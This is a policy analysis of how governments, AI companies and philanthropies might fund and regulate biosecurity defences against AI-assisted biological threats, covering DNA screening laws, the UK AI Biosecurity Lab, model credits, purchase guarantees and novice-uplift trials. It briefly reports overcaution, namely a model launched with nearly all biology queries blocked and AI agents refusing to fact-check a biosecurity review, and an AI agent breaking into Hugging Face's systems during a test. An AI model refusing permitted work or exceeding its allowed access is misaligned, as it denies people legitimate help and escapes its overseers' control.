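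California had considered a more flexible design. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1864* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have let companies follow either the framework or regulations from the state health department, which the department could have updated as federal policy changed. The final law gives companies more certainty, but the technology moves quickly, so the standard they follow may become outdated.

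The practical burden should be modest at first. The new federal policy is stricter than California's in most respects, so a provider that meets it will probably have little to add beyond the public attestation. The burden would grow if several states adopted different lists of dangerous sequences or different rules for checking customers, because a provider would then need to sort its orders by destination. S. 3741 would replace voluntary federal guidance, but it would not necessarily prevent this, because it has no clause that overrides state law. Congress would have to add one, and states with stricter rules would probably object.

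### Extending the duty to developers of AI models

S. 3741 and AB 1864 cover DNA, RNA and the machines that make them, so a group that releases a biological AI model has no duty under either. The Senate bill would use such models to aid screening. NIST would build prototypes that predict what a sequence does, to help keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date.

California regulates some AI developers separately through SB 53. CEB's *2026 Key Statutory Developments*, a guide for lawyers, calls it the country's most comprehensive AI transparency law. SB 53 targets companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, not the universities that produce most biological models.

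A DNA provider can add the cost of screening to its price, but an academic group with no paying users cannot. If managed access for one model cost $50,000 a year, a group with an annual grant of $200,000 would spend a quarter of it on controls. Many groups would decide not to release their models, which would protect the public but deprive other scientists of useful tools.

The duty would also be harder to enforce on research groups that release models than on DNA providers. A DNA provider ships orders every week, so an inspector can test it repeatedly and stop the next shipment. A research group may release a model only once, and fining it afterwards would not recall the weights, so the duty would have to apply before release. Scientists would probably see that as a restriction on publishing and resist it far more than checks on DNA shipments.

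As with DNA, a mandate would stop other groups from free-riding on those that restrict their models, but only in countries with the same rule.

Legislators could keep the cost down by requiring little of most developers. Suppose researchers release 600 biological models a year and a short risk assessment costs $500 for each, or $300,000 in total. If 5% of the models need managed access for five years, 150 would eventually need it at any one time. At $50,000 a year each, hosting them would cost $7.5 million a year, though a shared platform could reduce that considerably. These figures are invented, but they suggest that hosting a few dangerous models would cost far more than assessing all of them, and that public money should go to hosting first.

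The duty could also fall on companies that run biological models for paying users. They have revenue and customer accounts, and they could check users much as a DNA provider checks buyers. Legislators could start with these companies, although such a rule would not cover models that anyone can download. S. 3741 would require NIST to set up a "governance sandbox" in which outside experts help test different methods of oversight, and the duty could be tried there on a small scale.

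A mandate may add little to what funders can already require of academics, since most university groups depend on public money. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research, which Nextgov reported, already applies to them through their institutions. A funder that applied the policy to AI models could pay for the controls in the same grant.

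## The case for funding defences directly

Grant conditions and mandates miss some sources of synthetic DNA, such as small foreign sellers and the benchtop synthesisers that laboratories already own. Detection systems and vaccines still help after somebody has exploited one of these gaps. The argument for direct funding is that money does the most good when funders buy such defences themselves, with governments, AI companies and philanthropies sharing the cost.

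Controls on AI models have gaps too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out that people can download open models, modify them and run them without any company watching. SecureBio wants defences that do not depend on any single company's safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a similar aim. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, explains that the foundation will favour "pathogen-agnostic" measures, which work even if nobody knows in advance what the pathogen will be. These include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and some detection methods.

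Vaccine stockpiles and early-warning systems still work if others refuse to contribute, so free-riding does less damage to defences than to access controls. But detection and treatment help only once a pathogen is spreading, so they cannot replace screening, and the Commission asks for both.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026, is the clearest example of shared funding. Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Cabinet Office says the lab has up to £300m in backing, a third of it public money.

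| Contributor | Stated value | What it will provide |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100m | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100m | Compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100m | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Basecamp Research | None given | Its AI biology models and technical expertise |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Research collaborations and possibly access to its models |

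The lab is part of a £165m National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the other £65m will strengthen surveillance and develop countermeasures for priority pathogens. This money matters because AI tools that detect outbreaks are of little use without the capacity to collect samples and make vaccines. Britain already has some of this capacity. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion, a new Moderna vaccine factory at Harwell and early use of metagenomic sequencing on clinical and wastewater samples.

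The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The government wants it to attract technical staff from industry and move as fast as a company. It also intends the lab to accept philanthropic money, which could let it grow without waiting for the next budget. But a future government might treat those donations as a reason to reduce its own funding.

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government named no director, site or start date for the lab, and gave no time period for its £100m. That would be £25m a year over four years, but only £10m a year over ten. The lab is evidence of who is willing to contribute, but not yet of what the contributions achieve.

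### Why credits differ from cash

A credit lets the recipient use a company's models or computers up to a stated value. That value can be very different from what the credit costs the company or what it is worth to the recipient.

Suppose a company gives a laboratory £100m of model credits, valued at its normal prices. If running the models costs the company 40% of the price, the gift costs it £40m. If the laboratory would have spent only £25m of a cash grant on models, the credits save the laboratory £25m. The other £75m of credits may still be useful, but the laboratory would have preferred technicians or equipment.

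The amount of credits a laboratory can use depends on how much other work it can afford. If every £1 spent on staff and experiments required 25p of model use, the UK lab could use £25m of credits alongside its £100m of public money. The two companies have offered up to eight times that. The real ratio could be much higher, since AI agents that work for days use far more computing than a chatbot, and training a large biological model uses even more. OpenAI's contribution is more flexible because it includes general computing as well as model use.

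SecureBio's detection laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because of the cost of consumables, including flow cells, the disposable parts in which a sequencing machine reads DNA. Credits from an AI company would not fix this shortage because they cover computing, not laboratory supplies.

The imbalance was greater in a set of grants OpenAI made in August 2026. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced support for 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. The company committed $1 million in cash across all the projects, plus up to $1 million in credits for each, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. The credits could therefore be worth 14 times the cash, which averaged about $71,000 a project. One recipient, NTI, is studying how to share information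 about AI-related biological threats across borders. It plans to use its credits to label and analyse more material, but finding out which laws prevent sharing will mostly take staff time.

One advantage of credits is that they cost a company less than cash, so it may offer more. The promised access may be worth more than the credits themselves, because companies restrict what their models will do in biology, and vetted defenders can get capabilities that other customers cannot buy. This might greatly help a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions are refused by an ordinary chatbot.

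### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme

OpenAI will provide its models to the UK lab through Rosalind Biodefense, which it launched in May 2026. Besides free use of GPT-Rosalind, the programme offers help with launching defensive applications, and qualified applicants anywhere can apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes several early partners:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence does.
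- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is examining whether the model can help scientists choose better candidates for countermeasures.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add it to a platform for engineering proteins.
- CEPI has access for its work on faster vaccines, including vaccines for the Ebola outbreak that was under way at the launch.

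Livermore can check the model's suggestions in its own laboratories, but a small university team might not be able to afford the experiments. The partners described their goals and gave no results, which is reasonable for a launch but leaves the programme's benefit unknown. OpenAI accepts that practical use will determine the value of such tools and has promised to publish general findings where that is safe.

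### Depending on a company whose products need assessing

The same package gives another £120m of public money to the AI Security Institute, Britain's separate body for testing AI models. Because it is separate, the institute should be able to criticise OpenAI or Anthropic without putting the AI Biosecurity Lab's credits at risk.

But the lab cannot avoid judging the models. Its scientists will use them on real biological problems every day, and may be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous help or misses an obvious threat. The medicines regulator plans to work with the lab on regulating AI-designed drugs. If the lab's staff find a serious fault, they will have to report on companies that supply up to two-thirds of the lab's stated backing.

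A company can also withdraw access. OpenAI wants to be able to narrow or revoke a defender's access as circumstances change, with good reason, since someone could steal a defender's account. But if the lab built its warning system around one model and then lost access to that model, engineers would have to replace and retest the system, perhaps during an outbreak. OpenAI also excludes some uses, including dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. This restriction is sensible, but it gives the supplier some say over a public body's research.

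Announcing the package, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. The lab will have other suppliers, including London-based Basecamp Research, and it could reduce its dependence further by testing every important system on a second company's model. It could also keep a cash reserve. If replacing one supplier's models cost £5m a year, a reserve covering one year would take 5% of the public money. Contracts could require long notice of any withdrawal, except in a security emergency, and explicitly allow the lab to publish criticism.

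### The Commission's list and a $1 million prize

In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense in July 2026. It calls for investment in six areas:

- surveillance and forecasting across human, animal, plant and environmental data
- diagnostics, the search for countermeasures and response planning
- microbial forensics, including ways to trace a pathogen to the laboratory it came from
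- marks and records that let investigators trace AI-generated sequences
- secure facilities for testing models before release
- screening that adapts to new designs, covering DNA providers, benchtop machines and remotely operated laboratories

The last three are mostly about prevention, so the Commission is asking governments for controls as well as defences. It wants the datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. It also wants government agencies to share information about threats with companies, and companies to give agencies access to advanced models. This exchange could cost little money, though it would make agencies more dependent on the companies.

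The list is less useful as a budget because the Commission gives no amounts or order of priority and does not divide the cost between governments, industry and foreign partners. Some of its evidence is also weak. It cites two of OpenAI's own announcements for its claim that biological models can sort surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method.

The Department of Homeland Security is already paying for a small part of the first area through a prize for algorithms that find known and unknown threats in metagenomic data from the environment. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) describes three stages with a total pool of $999,990. The eight finalists, who include university teams and private companies, each receive up to $10,000. Up to three of them will then win up to $75,000 each and compete for a top prize of $450,000, a second prize of $150,000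 and honourable mentions totalling $74,990.

A prize is cheap for the department because the losers pay for most of their own work. The remaining prizes total about $900,000, so a finalist with an average chance can expect at most about $112,500. A team that spends more than that must be hoping for something else, such as a later contract. Prizes suit software because a few good programmers can enter with little equipment. The department would still have to pay to collect and sequence the samples that the winning algorithm needs.

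### How a purchase guarantee works

Few companies could develop a vaccine or drug in the hope of winning a prize this size. They need to know that somebody will buy the product even if no outbreak occurs. The Commission wants investment in finding countermeasures but does not propose guaranteed purchases.

Suppose a countermeasure would cost a company €50m to develop. The company would earn €400m after manufacturing costs if an outbreak came, but the chance of an outbreak is only 5%. Its expected income is 5% of €400m, or €20m. It would lose €30m on average, so it does not develop the product.

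A government can close the gap by promising to buy enough of the finished product to earn the company €30m, whether or not there is an outbreak. Expected income then rises to €50m and the company breaks even. The company would probably ask for more, since investors want a profit.

The government could instead promise a higher price during an outbreak, but the company would have to earn €1 billion from the outbreak to break even on average (5% of €1 billion is €50m), and it would still lose its €50m in 19 cases out of 20. Investors might reasonably doubt that any government would pay so much in an emergency, when it could threaten to override the company's patents.

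The example so far assumes that development is certain to succeed. If the chance of success is only 50%, expected outbreak income falls to €10m and the gap grows to €40m. The guarantee would then pay out only half the time, so it must be worth €80m to close the gap. A €40m grant would also close it and would cost the government the same on average.

| | Development succeeds | Development fails | Average government payment |
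|---|---|---|---|
| €80m purchase guarantee | Government pays €80m | Government pays nothing | €40m |
| €40m grant | Government pays €40m | Government pays €40m | €40m |

Under a purchase guarantee, the company spends its own money on development, so it has a strong reason to abandon a failing project early. A grant suits a small company that cannot raise €50m. A government could also combine the two, paying for early research with a grant and promising to buy the product if it passes its trials.

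The government can also guarantee to buy the wrong product. A vaccine against one virus is of little use if a different virus causes the next outbreak, and stockpiled doses eventually expire. The government could promise to buy a drug that works against a family of viruses, but defining success in the contract would be harder. A contract for masks or air-cleaning equipment, which do not depend on the pathogen, would be much simpler.

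### Where the philanthropic money goes

Philanthropies fund some of the same work as governments, but usually in smaller amounts and at an earlier stage. The grants below, three of them from Coefficient Giving, show the range of this funding.

| Funder | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | SecureBio, faster outbreak detection | $17.2m |
| Coefficient Giving | SecureBio, Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3.43m |
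| Hewlett Foundation | University of Virginia, study of how much AI helps novices | $3.4m |
| Sentinel Bio, advising another donor | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, general support | $1.076m |
| Coefficient Giving | University of Pretoria, far-UVC study | $754,525 |
| Coefficient Giving | Brown University, Pandemic Center | $450,000 |

SecureBio will use the OpenAI Foundation's grant to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from 14 days to three. It will also sequence more material and collect nasal swabs in three more cities. Speed matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections doubled every five and a half days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when a quarter as many people had been infected.

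Most of the time saved will come from better transport, automation and data processing, so a science funder might reject such a proposal for lack of novelty. The grant pays for a demonstration, and SecureBio says a system to protect a whole country would need much more money. If the demonstration works, governments will have a better idea of what they would be buying and what it would cost.

SecureBio's AI team also tests OpenAI's models, so the grant creates a conflict of interest. The AI and detection teams have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables. The grant can be spent only on detection and doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These precautions help, but SecureBio as a whole could still gain from a second grant, and testers might soften their criticism without being asked. The industry's AI Safety Fund has also paid SecureBio to evaluate AI agents, according to the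 Frontier Model Forum. A pooled fund like this makes a tester less dependent on any one company, but the tester still depends on the industry for money.

The Hewlett Foundation's grant avoids that problem because Hewlett does not sell AI models. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a plan to recruit about 150 biology students and randomly assign them to use either a frontier AI model or only web search. The students will write or correct laboratory protocols. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will then try the protocols in a laboratory without knowing which group wrote them. It will use only harmless organisms and standard cell lines. The researchers will also test whether they can remove risky knowledge from a model without making it less useful. The study should help funders judge how much defence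 is needed, although it is not itself a defence.

Much larger sums may follow. According to Zaremba, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in its AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people. He does not give biosecurity's share. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) report in *Public Data for Health* that the foundation also expects to put $25 billion into AI resilience and the life sciences in the years ahead, and has already committed more than $125 million to open health data.

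### Whether AI companies should have to pay

So far, AI companies' contributions to biosecurity have been voluntary. The argument for making them pay is that their models add to the risk while others bear most of the harm. Economists make the same argument for charging factories for their pollution.

How much AI developers should pay depends on how much risk AI adds. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic outbreak is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it. AI then accounts for a sixth of the risk, and its developers might fairly pay £50m of a £300m defence that works against every kind of outbreak. If AI raised the chance to 2%, their share would be half. Nobody knows the real figures, so any exact share would be hard to defend. But taxpayers should probably pay part of the bill, since they would need protection from natural outbreaks even without AI.

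A levy would be the most predictable way to collect the money. A 0.1% charge on £100 billion of AI revenue would raise £100m a year in cash. Companies that now give nothing would have to contribute, and a public body could choose what to buy. However, revenue is a poor guide to biological risk. A company that sells customer service chatbots might pay millions, while a university that released a dangerous biological model for free would pay nothing. The government could charge less to companies whose safeguards passed an independent test, which would also preserve their incentive to improve them.

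Liability would link payment to actual harm, but a court would have to decide how much a model contributed. This would be difficult if the attacker had used two companies' chatbots, published papers and a commercial DNA supplier. Even a successful claim would produce money only after the outbreak, too late to build a system to warn of it.

Gifts are faster than either. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a US$1 billion commitment to cyberdefence, less than two months after its own AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). A government would probably have needed much longer to pass and collect a levy.

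But a company decides when to give, and it can choose a form that promotes its own products. Its rivals can give nothing and still benefit. A large gift may also make politicians less willing to impose rules, or make the company feel safer about releasing a riskier model. Overall risk would then rise if the new defence offset only part of the added risk. A faster warning system, for instance, would not stop the first people from being infected.

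### When a few donors set the agenda

The same few philanthropies support many of the organisations that advise governments on biosecurity. Longterm Wiki records that Coefficient Giving gave the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense $5.2 million in 2022 and $4.6 million in 2025. Its *Sentinel Bio Grant* records the $1.076 million for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, partly to help the centre inform senior decision-makers. Sentinel Bio's staff also wrote the IFP guide to DNA security.

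That does not make the advice wrong, and donors naturally support people who share their concerns. But an official who hears similar recommendations from the Commission, Johns Hopkins and IFP might mistake these for three independent opinions, although two philanthropies support the three organisations. Donors' priorities also affect which questions people study. In its 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for work on preventing and responding to engineered biological threats. A health or farming ministry might care more about influenza or crop disease, and an organisation that depends on the donor has less reason to work on those.

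New donors could make the field less dependent on the old ones, but the OpenAI Foundation may soon be bigger than all of them. If it spent 2% of its planned $25 billion on biosecurity, that would be $500 million, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving's programme has given so far. 112.ua's *There's a bigger story in the OpenAI for-profit news* reports that the foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured. A rule that reduced OpenAI's profits could therefore reduce the money available for defences, so the foundation and those it funds have a reason to dislike such a rule.

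A pooled fund would give each donor less control over which projects are funded. The Pandemic Fund (2026), an international fund for outbreak preparedness, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. It expects recipient countries to invest $1.56 billion of their own and international partners to add $2.5 billion, though some of that might have been spent anyway. AI companies and philanthropies could pay into a similar fund for AI-related defences, and an independent board could choose the projects and publish its reasons.

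Donors might give less if they could not choose the recipients or take credit for particular projects. Governments could make up some of the difference by paying for the work that most needs independence, such as testing models and deciding which threats to prioritise. A company's gift of computing would compromise independence less in vaccine design, where laboratory results can show whether the model was right.

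## The case against special security spending

Shared screening tools, grant conditions, mandates and joint laboratories rest on the assumption that AI biology needs extra security money. Some researchers doubt that AI has made an attack much easier, and others fear that security will draw attention away from medicine. Defensive research can itself cause accidents. Applicants also have an incentive to redescribe their existing work to qualify for any new budget. Most critics support some safeguards, but together their objections make a serious case against a special budget.

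### Whether AI makes an attack much easier

Sceptics point out that knowing how an experiment works is different from being able to do it. At the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' report on AI and biological risks, some participants cautioned that the need for hands-on skill, the variability of experiments and limited data still hold people back. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between a model's test scores and an estimate of real danger.

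The sceptics' best evidence is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with no protocols or technical help. Their tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

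The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with chatbots and 12% of those without to succeed. One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

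But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Some intermediate results also suggested that chatbots helped. More of the chatbot group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of that group kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore suggests that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices modest help at most, but it does not show that they gave none.

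Evidence from novices is also a poor guide to what AI does for experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas a trained biologist can do both. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training to gain more than complete beginners, and specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth. Trials with expert teams are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and the work needs closer oversight.

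The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, an AI company, which reported an exercise in June 2026. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned defences against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without the AI model, so the time saved is only an estimate. In a separate Anthropic trial, five teams of non-experts used the model to plan attacks, and every plan had critical gaps.

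### What later trials and newer models add

SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the Boston participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks to find out why so few had succeeded at one of the core tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the original analysis credited 56 people in the chatbot group with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

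Chatbots had often given the others bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find a larger effect. They concede that people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work anyway. In a companion article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience as a safeguard, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio, which published both articles, has an interest in showing that the risk is serious, but the notebook evidence is specific enough for others to check.

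Other trials give mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several, including a 2024 trial in which 30 experts gained no significant help from Claude 3 and a later one in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The much-quoted computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so accuracy rose by a slightly smaller factor. But on a set of long virology tasks, novices did about as well without chatbots as with them.

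A small trial from November 2026 is more reassuring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices who had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half using a new model called Beam and half using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and the report concludes that neither model materially helps novices. However, nobody worked with only the internet, so the trial cannot measure how much the models added, and five hours is very short compared with eight weeks.

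AI may also reduce the need for practical skill. Participants in the Boston trial could use GPT-5 only in the trial's last two weeks. GPT-5 later suggested changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still had to build and stock the laboratory and fix some of its faults, and its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work.

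This leaves funders uncertain, but better evidence is fairly cheap. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Most of that was a fixed cost that would not rise much if participants tried another model. Two such trials a year would cost about $3.8 million, roughly an eighth of the lowest yearly sum that NTI wants Congress to set aside for biosecurity. The results could change budgets, because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associate a fivefold effect in a repeat trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

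But a funder that waited for proof would probably act too late. Developers released four new frontier models while the Boston trial was running, and safeguards can take months to build. The sceptics' evidence is strongest against expensive measures aimed only at novices with chatbots. It has little bearing on spending to stop insiders and trained attackers, and even less on outbreak detection, which would be useful even if AI added no risk.

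### Medical needs that security might crowd out

A different objection is that governments are so worried about misuse that they neglect the benefits. Lu and Lewis (2025) argue in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (*Trends in Biotechnology*) that calling AI biology "dual-use" leads policymakers to ask how to limit the worst risks while losing as few benefits as possible. That treats the benefits as if they will arrive by themselves.

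Lu and Lewis think companies often will not pay to develop AI-designed products that would earn little, such as new antibiotics or treatments for ultra-rare diseases. An AI model needs a well-chosen research question, and its designs need long laboratory follow-up. They therefore want public money to go to these neglected needs. They also want governments to train people in both biology and computing, and to back projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, such as a proposal to sequence the wildlife of US public lands and use the data to train AI models.

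The case for funding antibiotics instead is a strong challenge because it uses the same economic argument as the case for security spending. Markets underpay for both antibiotics and protection against pandemics, so a government cannot choose between them on the basis of market failure alone. Patients with untreatable infections are also ill now, whereas an AI-assisted attack may never happen.

But Lu and Lewis propose investing in benefits alongside security, not cutting security. They also want governments to provide central tests of what biological models can do, which is a form of security spending, because leaving every developer to design its own tests would slow innovation. The sums now under discussion would not crowd out much medicine either, since NTI's proposed 1–2% of federal biotechnology investment would leave at least 98% for everything else. Whether that 1–2% would do more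 good in medicine depends on how much risk the security spending removes.

Security measures can hold researchers back far more by limiting their access to AI models than by reducing their grants. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not easily separate helpful uses from harmful ones. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the job by hand. Similar refusals could delay a scientist working on antibiotics by months, even if their funding stayed the same.

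Cutting the security budget would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because companies need a reliable way to verify scientists before they can safely answer more of their questions. Critics who care most about medical benefits therefore have a reason to support spending on verification, as long as the funder checks that scientists' access improves.

### When defensive research adds danger

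Some work meant to protect the public could harm it. To prepare for a threat, scientists may study a dangerous pathogen, test whether an AI model can design something harmful, or collect sensitive data in one place. An accident could release the pathogen, and someone could steal the design or the data.

Lu and Lewis raise this concern about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a model. A chatbot's answers can stay on a computer, but testers of a biological model may need a real experiment to find out whether a design works, and a successful test could create the hazard they were worried about. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Sudarshan and Hersman, argues more broadly that AI will probably let more people carry out more ambitious experiments, some of them in laboratories with little safety experience. Even if everyone means well,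 there will be more chances for accidents.

A defensive programme could add more risk than it removes. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 0.9%, but the work takes place in 20 laboratories, each with a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an equally bad accident. Together the laboratories add about 0.2 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the programme removes. If five laboratories could do the same work, they would add only 0.05 points, and the programme would make the public safer. These figures are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to estimate, but the example suggests that funders should concentrate hazardous work in a few good laboratories instead of spreading grants widely.

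Governments already take the danger seriously. Lu and Lewis note that in June 2025 the NIH ended funding for research that gives pathogens new capabilities. Such a broad ban is easy to enforce, but it can stop studies that would have helped with vaccines or treatments.

Case-by-case review is the usual alternative. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a three-phase procedure to AI biology. An institution identifies whether a project could be misused, weighs the risks against the benefits, and then decides whether and how the project should go ahead. The institution repeats the last phase as the project develops, because a project that looks harmless can produce a worrying result halfway through.

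Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the 2024 US policy gave top priority to experiments that could make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, whichever pathogen the researchers started with. They want AI models to be evaluated on the same principle before release. A list of named organisms is easier to apply, but it can give reviewers false confidence when a model produces something new.

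Sudarshan and Hersman would add a shared register of accidents and near misses involving AI, as well as containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules on when an experiment must stop. They also want grant-makers and investors to consider safety standards before they fund work.

None of these checks is foolproof. A university that reviews its own project may also stand to gain the grant, so funders should pay for an outside review of the most hazardous work. They should also ask whether a safer experiment would answer the question, as Hong and colleagues did when they chose a virus that causes no disease. The objection applies to only part of the security budget, because cleaning indoor air, checking DNA customers and sampling wastewater do not require anyone to make a pathogen more dangerous.

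### Old research under a new label

Another argument against special security spending is that scientists will describe ordinary research as biosecurity if biosecurity money is easier to win. This is more a suspicion than a documented problem in AI biology, but the incentive is obvious, and "dual-benefit" is loose enough to cover almost any work on infection, proteins or DNA.

A biosecurity fund can end up paying for ordinary research presented as security work. For example, a laboratory that designs proteins for cancer drugs might win £2m from the fund by adding a page to its proposal explaining that the same methods could one day be used to detect toxins. If a research agency would have funded the project anyway, the biosecurity fund has saved that agency £2m and bought no extra security. If the agency would have rejected the project, the fund may have paid for second-rate cancer research.

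A funder could first check whether a project would be funded without its security claims, by removing them from the proposal and having ordinary scientific reviewers score what is left. If the reviewers would fund it, the security budget should cover only the extra cost of the security features. The secure data service in the earlier joint-funding example would still qualify for security money, because a research funder alone would have rejected it.

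The funder should also ask whether anyone will measure a security outcome. Activity is easy to count but tells a funder little about protection.

| Project | Easy to count | Better evidence of security |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software | Orders checked | Share of dangerous trial orders caught, and number of false alarms |
| Managed access service | Registered users | Share of unsuitable trial applicants refused, and waiting time for genuine ones |
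| Outbreak detection | Samples sequenced | Days from sample to confirmed warning, and number of false alarms |
| Vaccine design model | Designs produced | Time to a design that passes an independent laboratory test |

BioWatch, a US programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities early, shows why the table should include false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists notes that harmless natural microbes have often set it off, which damaged trust in the system. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one sample in 1,000 will raise about 365 false alarms a year if it tests 1,000 samples a day, and officials may then ignore a real one.

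Applicants could try to get around both tests. They might falsely claim that nobody else would fund them, so the funder should ask to see their earlier applications and rejections. They might also choose a measure they are sure to do well on, so an independent tester could set it instead. The funder could hold back a fifth of the grant until the tester publishes the result. It should pay this even if the result is disappointing, since otherwise the grantee would have a reason to hide failures.

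Strict tests could also exclude worthwhile projects. No one can count the attacks that a vaccine platform prevented, so a funder has to accept evidence from drills and laboratory trials. Some basic research will improve security only after many years, and nobody can measure that benefit now. A research agency can still fund that work on its scientific merits, without taking money from a security budget. Routine maintenance of a screening tool should pass easily, because few research panels would pay for it and a tester can quickly check whether the tool still works.

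## How much risk the spending removes, and at what cost

Few biosecurity measures have estimates of both their cost and the harm they prevent. Synthesis screening has two such estimates, one for the EU and one for Britain. RAND's EU estimate, published in March 2026, compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research grants and a legal mandate. Each option's expected benefits are several times its costs, but that result depends heavily on a forecast of how likely a human-caused pandemic is.

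RAND discloses that Sentinel Bio, IBBIS's main recent funder, commissioned the study. It also describes the work as independently initiated and says donors have no influence over its findings. Sentinel Bio would still welcome a favourable result, so the assumptions deserve a close look.

### How the EU model works

The model counts only the costs and benefits that a policy would add to current practice, so its estimate for a mandate excludes orders that careful companies already check. The costs are government administration, researchers' compliance work, providers' screening, and research that people delay, abandon or move abroad. The benefits are reductions in expected harm from pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, smaller outbreaks that spread worldwide, disruption to farming, and local accidents or attacks. The model does not count jobs or economic growth as benefits.

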